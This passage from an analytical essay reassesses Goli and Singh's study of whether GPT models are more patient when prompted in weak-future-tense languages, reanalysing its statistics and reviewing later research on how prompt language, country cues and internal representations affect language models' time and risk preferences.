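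GPT-3.5 is harder to compare with people. It chose the later reward less often than a typical person probably would, and unlike people, it did not respond to higher interest rates. This lack of response is more informative than the low share of later rewards it chose, because an impatient person and a model whose choices don't depend on the payment can produce the same share for different reasons.

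### What Goli and Singh concluded

Goli and Singh concluded that asking GPT for its preferences directly could mislead researchers. The answers changed with the model, the language and whether the prompt asked for reasoning, and none of the methods reproduced human discount rates. Goli repeated the warning in *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses* (2024), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes *Marketing Science*. He and Singh recommended using the models to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test on people. For example, the reasons a model gives in different languages might point to factors that matter to different groups of customers.

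They were more positive about the language comparison. They wrote that GPT was more patient in weak-FTR languages and that this agreed with earlier research on people. They took this as a sign that the models could pick up differences between groups.

The estimated difference in patience between two languages can be accurate even if both estimates are wrong, but only if the error is the same in both. If GPT-4 misread the amounts more often in Bengali than in German, or had a stronger bias towards the first option in one of them, its estimated patience could differ between those languages even if it weighted future rewards the same way in both. Goli and Singh found that the answers depend strongly on things other than the rewards, so this is a serious possibility.

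The agreement with human research is also less impressive than it seemed in 2023. Goli and Singh compared their results with Chen's survey and with the bilingual experiment by Ayres and colleagues, but the experiment's main estimate depends on a questionable control variable.

In their introduction, Goli and Singh credit both models with the "ability to identify relevant language structures". The experiment doesn't support that. Like the experiments with bilinguals, it changed the entire language of each question, so the models may have responded to any difference between a Malay prompt and a Russian one.

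## What the 22-language comparison can show

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward in 23.2% of its answers in weak-FTR languages and 20.4% in strong-FTR languages. But any two groups of languages will differ somewhat, because languages differ in many ways besides grammar. So before asking what caused the 2.8-point gap, we should check whether it is larger than we would expect between two groups picked at random.

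### 138,600 answers from 22 languages

All answers in a given language have the same future-time-reference (FTR) label. The 6,300 German answers are all labeled weak-FTR, and the 6,300 Italian answers are all labeled strong-FTR. The comparison between the two classes therefore has only 22 observations, one for each language. Similarly, taking each patient's blood pressure 6,300 times in a 22-patient drug trial would give a very precise measurement for each patient, but there would still be only 22 patients for testing whether the drug works.

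*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as measurements of separate units. Starting a fresh conversation for every question, as Goli and Singh did, doesn't avoid it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers to a prompt may be independent draws from one model, but they are not like answers from separate people.

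Goli and Singh allow for some of this dependence in their standard errors by treating the 100 answers in each cell (one language, one wait and one rate of return) as related. But they treat different cells as independent, so the German answers about a 25% return and those about a 50% return count as separate evidence about weak-FTR grammar. If a quirk of the German prompt made GPT-3.5 favour the later reward, it could affect all 63 German cells.

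Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the right adjustment depends on how a study selects its units and assigns its treatments. Here the "treatment" is grammar, which is the same for every answer in a language, so the errors should be clustered by language. If Goli and Singh were describing these 22 languages rather than sampling from all the world's languages, the small standard error would be justified for a purely descriptive claim, but not for a claim about grammar, because each language has a single grammar and many other features that could affect the answers.

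### A lower bound on the uncertainty

The shares for Malay (37.2%) and Russian (6.6%) are enough to show that the gap is not statistically significant.

Malay is 14.0 points above the weak-FTR average of 23.2%. The nine other weak-FTR languages must balance this, and they vary least if all nine have the same share, about 21.6%. The squared distances from the average then add up to 218. Russian is 13.8 points below the strong-FTR average, and the same reasoning gives at least 208 for that group. Dividing the total of 426 by 20 (the 22 languages minus the two averages) and taking the square root gives a spread within the groups of at least 4.6 points. The standard error of the gap is therefore at least

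4.6 × √(1/10 + 1/12) ≈ 2.0 points

and the gap is at most 1.4 standard errors. With 22 languages, it would have to be about 2.1 standard errors to reach the usual threshold for significance.

This bound is generous because it assumes that the other 20 languages hardly differ. A regression that Goli and Singh ran for another purpose allows a better estimate. Giving each language its own average raised the share of variance it explained from 0.6% to 4.8%. Differences between languages therefore account for about 4.2% of the variance in single answers, which implies a spread of about 8.7 points between languages of the same class.

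| What the standard error treats as independent | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, as published | 0.7 points | 4.0 | below 0.001 |
| Languages, with the smallest possible spread | 2.0 points | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| Languages, with the estimated spread | 3.7 points | 0.75 | 0.46 |

With the estimated spread, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 5 points in favour of strong-FTR languages to almost 11 points in favour of weak-FTR ones. The data are compatible with grammar having a sizeable effect in either direction or no effect at all.

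Collecting more answers in the same languages would barely improve the precision of the comparison between the two classes. Answers in the same language are correlated, and survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per language and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same language. With n at 6,300 and ρ at about 0.044, the design effect is about 280, so the 138,600 answers give about as much precision as 500 independent ones.

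Without Malay and Russian, the averages are about 21.6% for the weak-FTR languages and 21.7% for the strong-FTR languages, so the gap disappears. This is a harsh test, because removing the two languages that most favour a hypothesis always weakens the evidence for it. Still, a general effect of grammar should be visible to some degree in the other 20 languages.

### Languages also differ when there is nothing to wait for

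GPT-3.5 also chose between two sums paid on the same date, where patience is irrelevant. Differences between languages explained about 9% of the variance in those answers, which implies a spread of about 13 percentage points in how often the model picked the larger sum. So the prompt language affected how well GPT-3.5 handled a trivial comparison more than it affected the model's choices between dates.

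A model can look patient because it handles a question poorly. Suppose GPT-3.5 picks an option by its position in some of its answers and takes the sooner reward in all the others. Picking by position leads to the later reward half the time. If the model picked by position in 74% of its Malay answers and 13% of its Russian ones, it would choose the later reward 37% of the time in Malay and 6.5% in Russian, even if it were no more patient in Malay.

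If the classes differ in patience, the gap between them should be most visible at long waits, because in the choice rule a difference in discount rates changes the odds more as the wait grows. *Exploring the Influence of Language on Time-Reward Perceptions in Large Language Models* (Goli and Singh, 2023), the first draft of their study, reports a gap of 2.5 points for waits of less than a year and 3.3 points for longer ones. These figures are statistically indistinguishable, so they don't support the patience reading, though with so few languages they don't rule out an increase either. The draft also reports that GPT-3.5 chose the later reward two to three times less often at the longer waits, so picking by position can't explain all its choices.

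### The gap in GPT-4's answers

GPT-4 responded to the size of the reward, so its discount rates deserve more attention. When it reasoned before choosing, the estimated δ was about 1.29 in weak-FTR languages and 1.39 in strong-FTR ones. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.041 and 0.043, and about 0.06 for the difference. The difference of 0.10 is about 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.10), so it is not statistically significant even using the published intervals.

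The gap for direct answers is larger, at 0.25, or about 2.8 standard errors on the same calculation. But these estimates pool all the answers in each class, and intervals from pooled answers are too narrow if they ignore differences between languages. Widening them by about a third would make the gap insignificant. For GPT-3.5, allowing for those differences made the standard error five times as large.

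Goli and Singh also report that the order of the languages, from least to most patient, changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and again when GPT-4 reasoned before answering. A language's grammar stays the same across models and methods, so most of the differences between languages must come from something that depends on the model and the method, though grammar could still have a small, constant effect.

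Malay and Russian are at opposite ends for GPT-4 too, with later-reward shares of 29% and 4.9% when it answered directly. If GPT-4 had chosen the later reward 16% of the time in every other language, these two alone would have produced a gap of about 2.2 points between the classes. The three studies use the same 22 languages with the same labels, and anything unusual about the Malay or Russian prompts could affect them all, so they can't count as three independent confirmations of the hypothesis.

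### How many languages would be enough

Suppose the true gap between the classes is 3 points and languages within a class have a spread of 8 points, slightly less than the estimate for GPT-3.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² / 3² ≈ 110 languages in each class.

The total is 220, and Chen's classification covers only 129. With ten weak-FTR and twelve strong-FTR languages, the comparison has about a 13% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. It could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points or more.

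Clustering the standard errors by language is also only a partial remedy with so few languages, because the usual formula then tends to make the errors too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8–12% with 11 to 20 clusters. Lin recommends averaging the answers within each unit as a first choice for studying differences between units. The GPT-3.5 calculations above follow this approach.

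### Related languages

Even 22 is too high a count of independent observations, because many of these languages are related. The ten weak-FTR languages include four Germanic languages (Danish, German, Norwegian and Swedish), the closely related Finnish and Estonian, and Malay and Indonesian, whose speakers can largely understand each other. Four of the twelve strong-FTR languages (French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish) descend from Latin.

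Malay and Indonesian mark the future in nearly the same way, which is a problem for the grammatical explanation however often GPT-3.5 chose the later reward in Indonesian. If it did so about as often as in Malay, the two languages are close to being one observation. If it did so much less often, something other than future marking must explain the difference.

Comparing languages within a family would control for some of their shared history, as Roberts and colleagues did for human savers. In this set, only the Indo-European family contains both strong-FTR and weak-FTR languages. English is the only strong-FTR language in its Germanic branch and the only language in the set that needed no translation, so the closest available comparison can't separate the effect of grammar from that of translation.

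Galton's problem can be severe. Roberts and Winters (2013), in *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, found unlikely statistical links between traits such as traffic accidents, extramarital sex and linguistic diversity. They attribute such links to common descent, the spread of traits between neighbours and noise in large datasets. A language model could reproduce similar correlations, because its training text comes from the same related and neighbouring cultures.

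Adding controls for language family and region is not a simple solution. *Weak theories and robustness* (Tallman, 2025) discusses a reanalysis in which family-specific effects generally disappeared when the researchers also controlled for location. But Tallman warns that adding variables can introduce bad controls, so researchers need a causal theory before choosing which variables to include. With only 22 languages, they could include very few controls anyway.

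Tallman also points out that theories that don't predict the size of an effect are hard to test. The savings hypothesis has this weakness when applied to models. It doesn't predict how much more patient a model should be in German than in French, so almost any gap in the right direction can seem to support it.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test would show whether the weak-FTR and strong-FTR labels matter. The researcher keeps each language's share of later-reward choices, assigns the weak-FTR label to a different set of ten languages, and calculates the gap again. A computer can try all 646,646 ways to choose ten languages from 22. The p-value is the fraction of labellings that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

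For GPT-3.5, the estimated spread between languages implies that about 45% of the possible labellings would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The real labels explain less than 3% of the variance between languages, while a random division into two groups would explain about 5% on average. An exact test requires a separate figure for each language, and Goli and Singh published replication files with their article.

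Shuffling languages one by one still treats related languages as independent. A stricter version would shuffle closely related languages as a block. If English is one block and the other four Germanic languages are another, the 22 languages make 13 blocks, five of them weak-FTR. There are then only 1,287 ways to assign the weak-FTR label.

A significant result would show that the labels separate prompts that get patient answers from those that get impatient ones better than chance. It would not establish that grammar is the cause, because the labels might do this only because they also separate regions or cultures. Researchers could check this by replacing future marking with many other linguistic features, as Roberts and colleagues did with the human data.

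### The reasons GPT-4 gave

Goli and Singh also analysed the 13,860 explanations that GPT-4 wrote when it reasoned before choosing. Any differences in its reasons between weak-FTR and strong-FTR languages might show how language affects the choice.

Goli and Singh translated the explanations into English, removed common words and numbers, and reduced the remaining words to their stems. They then applied latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that ignores word order and treats each text as a mixture of topics. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, chosen to account for which words occur together. They set the number of topics to four, merged two of them and named the results. The table shows how the topics differed in strong-FTR languages for the same offers.

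| Topic | Difference in strong-FTR languages | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and uncertainty | −0.209 | 0.025 |
| Investment and opportunity cost | +0.138 | 0.015 |
| Urgent and immediate needs | −0.083 | 0.021 |

The units are probably multiples of each topic's average prevalence. If so, strong-FTR explanations contained about 21% less discussion of risk and 14% more discussion of opportunity cost (what else one could do with the tokens). The topic shares in each text add up to one, so more of one topic means less of the others, and the three differences are not independent findings. The standard errors are again calculated as if cells were independent, so they are probably much too small.

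The topics are also less distinct than their names suggest. One of the two topics that make up "investment and opportunity cost" consists mostly of general words such as "option", "receive", "wait" and "month", and "invest" is the only one of its top 20 words that clearly fits the name. The top words for urgency include "n't", the end of contractions such as "don't". A translator who writes "don't" instead of "do not" can therefore change how much of the urgency topic the method finds in a text, even though that choice has nothing to do with urgent needs.

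The risk result appears to contradict the modal account. Robertson and Roberts found that English speakers express low certainty more often than Dutch speakers, so one might expect more doubt in explanations written in strong-FTR languages, but GPT-4 discussed risk less in those languages. This is only weak evidence against the account, because discussing risk is different from using words like "may", and the translation into English replaced the original verbs. Counting expressions of doubt in the original languages would be a better test.

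GPT-4's reasons also don't fit its choices well. Risk and urgent needs are usually arguments for taking a reward early. Explanations in strong-FTR languages contained less about both, yet GPT-4's choices in those languages were, if anything, slightly less patient. Opportunity cost could explain this if GPT-4 used it to argue for taking the tokens early and investing them, but the topic shares don't show which option an argument supported.

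### Why topics can't serve as controls

Comparing only explanations that discuss the same topics can remove part of the effect of grammar that a researcher wants to measure. The model writes its explanation after reading the prompt, so the prompt language influences which topics it discusses.

Suppose 40% of explanations in weak-FTR languages and 60% in strong-FTR languages discuss risk. In both groups, the model chooses the later reward 20% of the time when it has discussed risk and 50% of the time when it hasn't. Overall, it chooses the later reward 38% of the time in weak-FTR languages and 32% in strong-FTR languages. Comparing only answers that discuss risk, or only answers that don't, would show no difference between the groups, even though switching from a weak-FTR to a strong-FTR language lowered the overall rate by six percentage points.

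Controlling for topic can also create a difference between languages, as controlling for test scores may have done in the experiment with bilinguals. Suppose that GPT-4 discusses risk either because of the prompt language or because it treats the tokens as a doubtful currency. In a language where risk rarely comes up, a larger share of the explanations that discuss it will treat the currency as doubtful. Comparing only explanations that discuss risk would then mean comparing answers based on different assumptions about the reward. The topics of the explanations can suggest hypotheses, but they can't be used to separate the effect of grammar from the effects of everything else in the prompt.

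### Tokens and casino chips

"Chip" is one of the top 20 words in the risk topic, although the English questions offered tokens. The most likely explanation is that some translations used a word that can also mean gambling chips, such as French *jetons* or Spanish *fichas*. This is an inference from the word list, and the ambiguity may have arisen only when Goli and Singh translated the explanations back into English. If GPT-4 interpreted the reward as casino chips in some languages, that would help explain why its answers in those languages discussed risk, and it may also have made GPT-4 less likely to choose a three-year wait.

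The word "token" is ambiguous in English too. Goli and Singh print an explanation in which GPT-4 says that the value of tokens can fluctuate and mentions "token volatility", which fits a cryptocurrency better than a survey payment. The reward may therefore have meant different things in different languages, although the currency was nominally the same. Counting how often "chip" appears in the explanations from each language would show where this happened, and whether those languages are mostly in one class.

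Goli and Singh's currency check avoided the word. They estimated a δ of 1.188 for dollars in English and 1.287 for kroner in Danish, so GPT-4 was slightly less patient in Danish, the weak-FTR language. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.115, and a thousand kroner are worth much less than a thousand dollars, so the result is not evidence of a reversed effect either.

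## How later models choose, and what prompt language changes

Goli and Singh tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models' answers give the savings hypothesis little support. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of newer models' answers to the same questions in weak-FTR and strong-FTR languages. Researchers have measured how patient newer models are when asked in English. In separate work, they have varied the prompt language for choices about inconvenience, risk and social values.

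### Patient compared with whom?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models the 27-item Kirby questionnaire. The last column of the table converts each k into the extra money that someone with that k would want for waiting a year.

| Respondent | k | Answers that fit this k | Extra money wanted for a year's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% | 58% |
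| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% | 58% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% | 475% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% | 913% |

These models look much more patient than people, whereas GPT-4 looked less patient, but much of that difference comes from a change in the human comparison group. Goli and Singh compared GPT-4 with experiments that put human discount rates at roughly 9% to 33% a year. The human controls in the table come from a study of heroin patients, and their k implies a rate of 475%. GPT-4's rates of 183% to 208% correspond to a k of 0.005 to 0.006 over a one-year wait, so GPT-4 would also have looked patient beside those controls. The newer models, at 58% or more, would still look impatient beside people who discount at 33%.

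Judging by k alone, the newer models are about two to three and a half times as patient as GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different offers and wording, and the questionnaire's longest wait is only about six months.

A choice with a much longer wait gives clearer evidence. In prompts that set no deadline, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models either $20,000 in six months or $100,000 in ten years, which is a return of about 18% a year for waiting. Someone who discounts future money at 33% a year would take the $20,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chose to wait in 81% of 32 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 62.5%. When the later sum was $300,000, a return of about 33% a year, both models always waited. These two models are patient even by the stricter standard, at least over ten years, so GPT-4's impatience no longer describes language models in general.

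### One model, several discount rates

The low values of k in the questionnaire depend on its fixed offers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also kept the sooner payment and the delay in each item fixed and varied the later payment, up to 20 times the sooner one, until the model's answer flipped. With this method, Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire result and higher than that of the human controls. Qwen3-8B flipped on 8 of the 27 items, so the other 19 gave no estimate.

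Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B less responsive to money. It flipped on only 10 items, and on one of the others it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week because the $31 would be available immediately. When the prompt described the respondent as a heroin patient, the model once argued for taking $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. Qwen3-8B, given the same description and asked to reason, wrote about recovery and self-control and chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original items. It also chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

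Other small models don't trade money against delay in a regular way either. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted the formula

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d·d + b_p·r)

where d is the delay, r is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For an ordinary impatient chooser, b_d is negative and b_p is positive, so a longer delay requires a larger premium. In Qwen3-4B the relationship ran the other way, and longer delays required smaller premiums. Most of the versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 that they tested didn't show the expected pattern either, although the prompt told every model to weigh the payoff against the wait.

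The clear exception was Qwen3-8B, which had rarely changed its answer in the other test. A model can evidently look regular in one experiment and nearly unresponsive in another. Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning made models more consistent with the basic axioms of rational choice, so general incoherence does not fully explain the trouble with delays. All of these models are fairly small, so the results may not apply to larger ones such as GPT-5.4.

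Mazyaki and colleagues tried to change 12 models' patience directly by telling them to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Each model saw a list of eight choices and named the first one in which it would take the later payment. The researchers converted this answer into a discount factor, which is higher for a more patient chooser and could range from 0.62 to 0.95. A model that followed both instructions fully would shift by 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o shifted in the opposite direction from the instructions, and grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial.

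This kind of test would be useful before any comparison of languages. If a model's answers don't change when the prompt tells it to be future-oriented, we learn little from finding that they don't change between German and French.

### How a ceiling hides a language effect

A model that nearly always waits can also hide a real difference between languages. Suppose its yearly discount rate δ is 5% in German and 15% in French. With the choice rule that Goli and Singh used, a noise parameter μ of 0.2 and a gap of twelve months, it would choose the later reward this often:

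| Yearly rate offered | German (δ = 5%) | French (δ = 15%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 44% | 11 points |
| 25% | 71% | 60% | 10 points |
| 100% | 96% | 94% | 2 points |
| 200% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 0.3 points |

The discount rate is three times as high in French in every row, but the difference in choices between the two languages almost disappears when the offers are generous. At temperature 0 it disappears completely for every offer of 25% or more, because the later reward is the more likely answer in both languages. The difference also almost disappears when a model nearly always takes the sooner reward.

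Qwen3-4B was close to this ceiling in the investment test. Without a deadline, it chose the ten-year option in at least 97% of prompts whether the later sum was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. A researcher who translated those prompts into 22 languages could easily get a share near 100% in each one, and might wrongly conclude that language made no difference.

The Kirby questionnaire has a related weakness, because its fixed offers can distinguish only a few levels of k. This is probably why three of the four models have exactly the same value. If prompt language changed k only within one of those levels, the result would stay the same.

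A share in the middle of the range can also mislead about how much room there is for a language effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option 62% of the time overall, but it did so in 100% of prompts that listed the option second and 23% of those that listed it first, so the 62% mostly reflects position. To measure a language effect, researchers need offers on both sides of the point where the model switches options, and they need to check that the amount of money causes the switch.

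### The price of an hour's wait in four languages

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how prompt language affects patience in newer models. The researchers told six models to act as an assistant whose user had just arrived at a paid appointment. The user could get part of the price back for waiting another 60 minutes, and the model had to accept or decline for them. They tried 100 refunds between €0.10 and €1,000, five times each, and estimated the refund each model would accept half the time. They repeated the test in French, Dutch and Chinese.

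| Model | English (strong-FTR) | French (strong-FTR) | Dutch (weak-FTR) | Chinese (weak-FTR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

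The effect of language is large, but it doesn't follow future marking. If models were more patient in weak-FTR languages, they should require less money to wait in Dutch and Chinese. All six required more in Dutch than in English. English may be a special case, since the researchers wrote the original prompt in it and it makes up so much of the training data, so French is the fairer comparison. Only four of the twelve comparisons between French and a weak-FTR language go in the direction the savings hypothesis predicts.

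This is still not a direct test of the hypothesis, because discounting hardly matters over an hour. Even at a discount rate of 200% a year, an hour's delay lowers the value of an €80 appointment by about one cent. The prices instead reflect the value the model assigns to an hour of the user's time, or whether it treats the offer as credible. Every model turned down or undervalued some offers that involved no inconvenience, and when the researchers asked why, models often described such offers as suspicious. Llama may have refused €1,000 when prompted in Chinese for the same reason.

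Rewording the English prompt also changed the prices. GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user made the request in the first person. Mixtral's ranged from €0.55 when it reasoned first to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor. Each language had only one translation, so some of the differences in the table may come from the translator's wording. This is less plausible for Llama, whose price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version but was €6.14 in French.

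*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) better tests whether the wording of the instructions affects the results. In its ultimatum game, one model proposes how to split a sum and another accepts or rejects the proposal. The researchers ran the game with several versions of the instructions, including one in the language of the negotiation. Average opening offers in Punjabi were between 37.4 and 41.1, depending on the version, compared with 41.4 to 46.4 in the other languages. Punjabi had the lowest offers under every version, so chance differences in phrasing are unlikely to explain the gap.

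### Risk, culture and politics

Attitudes to risk matter for patience because a later payment may never come. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from OpenAI, to play the respondents of real surveys in Hong Kong and Nanjing. The models received each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and then chose between lotteries. The researchers summarised the choices with the utility function

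U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

where x is the payoff. A positive r means that the chooser avoids risk, and a higher r means that they avoid it more.

| Survey | Real respondents | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

The largest change was in GPT-4o's answers for Nanjing. An even chance of 3.85 or 0.10, two payoffs from that survey, is worth 1.975 on average. Someone with the real respondents' r would accept as little as 1.82 for certain instead. With GPT-4o's r, that amount would be 1.51 in English and 0.67 in Chinese.

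Chinese prompts made the simulated answers less accurate in all four comparisons, even though the models were imitating people who lived in Chinese cities. Song and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from English text and miss cultural cues in Chinese. GPT-4o's greater caution in Chinese should make a doubtful later payment less attractive. Its answers would then be less patient in Chinese, a weak-FTR language, contrary to the savings hypothesis. But o1-mini took more risk in Chinese when it simulated Hong Kong respondents, so the pattern isn't general.

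Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, report that GPT's answers put more weight on relationships and context in Chinese and were more individualistic and analytic in English. According to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, the experiments used GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and ran each measure 100 times per language. For one measure, the models estimated how likely a situation was to change, such as whether two children who fight in kindergarten might become lovers as adults. They gave such changes a higher probability in Chinese.

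So prompt language can change both what a model predicts about the future and the values it expresses. But the experiment doesn't link this effect to tense. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) also dispute how robust the cultural differences are.

According to PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, the same model also often leaned differently in its politics when prompted in Chinese than in English. It is hard to see how future marking would change someone's politics, so prompt language must affect answers in other ways too.

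Lu and colleagues also tested English prompts that described the respondent as an average person born and living in China. The answers moved towards those the models had given in Chinese. For these questions, a country cue could produce much of the shift that came from changing the language.

### One language and 193 countries

He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, tested country cues on a much larger scale. They asked five models the question about a 60-minute delay, always in English, and changed only the user's country, covering all 193 United Nations members. The offers ran from $1 to $25. They then checked how well each country's average income, and a patience score from surveys of people, predicted the price the model accepted. In the table, R² is the share of the variation between countries that a straight-line relationship accounts for.

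| Model | Average price, Africa | Average price, Europe | R² with income | R² with human patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, priced an hour in Europe nearly six times as high as an hour in Africa, although the grammar of the prompt never changed. For every model, income predicted these prices better than human patience did. This makes sense if the models treat an hour of waiting as an hour of lost earnings. The modest link with patience may partly reflect income too, if people in richer countries tend to be more patient.

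Some of the smaller differences come from the $25 limit. With one of the three wordings, Mistral Large 3 reached this limit for all 193 countries, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for most of them. Mistral's prices varied between countries with the other two wordings, so a test using only the wording that produced $25 everywhere could wrongly suggest that the user's country had no effect.

A model that infers the user's country from the prompt language could therefore produce a large language effect even if grammar had no influence. This inference doesn't fully explain the prices in *Cash or Comfort?*, because Chinese prompts often raised them, and Cedro and colleagues point out that the increases don't match differences in the cost of living.

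Country cues also seem to matter less for choices between payments. Mazyaki and colleagues told their 12 models that they were people living in Iran, the United States or Europe, and found no consistent change in patience. This is weak evidence, because many of those models barely responded to direct instructions about time either. But the tasks also differ, since local wages are a much better reason to price an hour of someone's time differently than to change one's mind about waiting three weeks for an extra cent.

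## Can the hypothesis apply to a machine?

Chen's hypothesis concerns people who have spoken a language all their lives. To explain why a model might answer differently in German and in French, it has to become an argument about models, with four premises:

1. People who write in a strong-FTR language have to mark the future in predictions, so a model's training text in that language is full of this marking.
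2. The model acquires a habit of separating the future from the present, and the habit operates when the prompt is in such a language.
3. The habit makes a future reward more distant, or its date more exact, in the model's internal representation of the offer.
4. Because of that representation, the model chooses the smaller-sooner reward more often.

The first premise is true of any model that learned a strong-FTR language from ordinary text. The other three are doubtful, and because of how Goli and Singh worded their questions, the argument depends mostly on the second.

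### A question without a future tense

In English, the sooner option reads "Receiving 1000 tokens in a month from now". "Receiving" has no tense, and only "in a month from now" places the payment in the future. The phrase isn't a prediction, so it lacks the future marking that, on Chen's account, makes English speakers impatient.

The English prompt uses the future tense once, in the reply that Goli and Singh wrote on the model's behalf ("I will choose either option (1) or (2)"). There it expresses an intention about the choice and has nothing to do with when the tokens arrive.

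The translated prompts may differ in whether they mark the payment as future. A French translator could write *recevoir* ("to receive") or *vous recevrez* ("you will receive"), and both are good French. If some prompts do mark it, the translator's choice is at least part of the reason.

None of this refutes the hypothesis, because Chen's claim is about a habit, which could influence answers even to a question without tense. But the hypothesis can apply to a model only if the model has such a habit.

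### One model, many languages

Someone who grew up speaking only German has linguistic habits formed by that language alone, but GPT-4 has a single set of parameters trained on German, English, Mandarin and many other languages together. If that training gave the model one general habit that held in every prompt language, the hypothesis would predict no gap in patience between German and French prompts. It would instead predict a gap between models. A model trained mostly on English would be impatient even when prompted in German.

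The hypothesis can explain a difference between a model's answers to prompts in different languages only if the model has separate habits that the prompt language switches on. Bilingual people are the closest human parallel. Ayres and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the time-related schemas in a language are "easily and immediately activated", although a questionable control variable weakens their main result. They also drew a distinction, which applies to models too, between a direct effect of the grammar and an indirect one, in which the language brings to mind its speakers' beliefs about time.

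Some evidence suggests that models process languages differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, wrote 400 short causal chains in matching English and Chinese, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads". They then measured attention, the numerical weights that control how much each token affects a language model's processing of later ones. A small Qwen model put more weight on subjects and opening words like "once" in Chinese, and more on verbs in English. Accuracy fell when the chains ran from effect to cause, especially in Chinese, where writers rarely use that order.

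This is the best available support for the second premise, since the model processed the same content differently in the two languages. English verbs also carry tense, so a habit of attending to time might show up as something like extra weight on them. But the experiment was about the order of causes and effects. Lower accuracy on a rare kind of sentence may only mean that the model had seen few examples of it. And when the model answered correctly, its internal representations of the Chinese and English versions were very similar, so differences in early processing may disappear before they affect an answer.

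Models can also fail to reproduce differences between speakers of different languages. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how people and models interpret demonstratives such as "this" and "that". In one condition, 81.5% of English speakers chose the same interpretation, compared with 52% of Chinese speakers. The models' answers were nearly the same in both languages and closer to English usage.

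According to *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), some studies of grammar in language models find that the models reuse internal mechanisms across languages, while others find components specific to one language. It is still an open question whether models handle future marking with shared or language-specific mechanisms.

### From tense to time, and from time to a choice

For the last two premises to hold, future marking has to affect how the model represents the date of a reward, and this representation has to affect the model's choice.

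*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changed the tense of a model's English output by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Tense therefore has an internal representation that researchers can manipulate. However, the study doesn't establish whether the model uses the same representation of the past for "he was" and "yesterday". The savings hypothesis requires a shared representation of this kind for the future. Marking the future with "will" can make thirteen months seem longer only if "will" and "in 13 months" affect the same representation of time.

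Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that produce its choices between sooner and later rewards. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, the upper half of the network. The activations there formed ordered clusters by time horizon, from seconds to centuries. Steering the activations at layer 22 multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. A feature of the prompt that pushed the activations in the same direction could presumably make the model more patient too.

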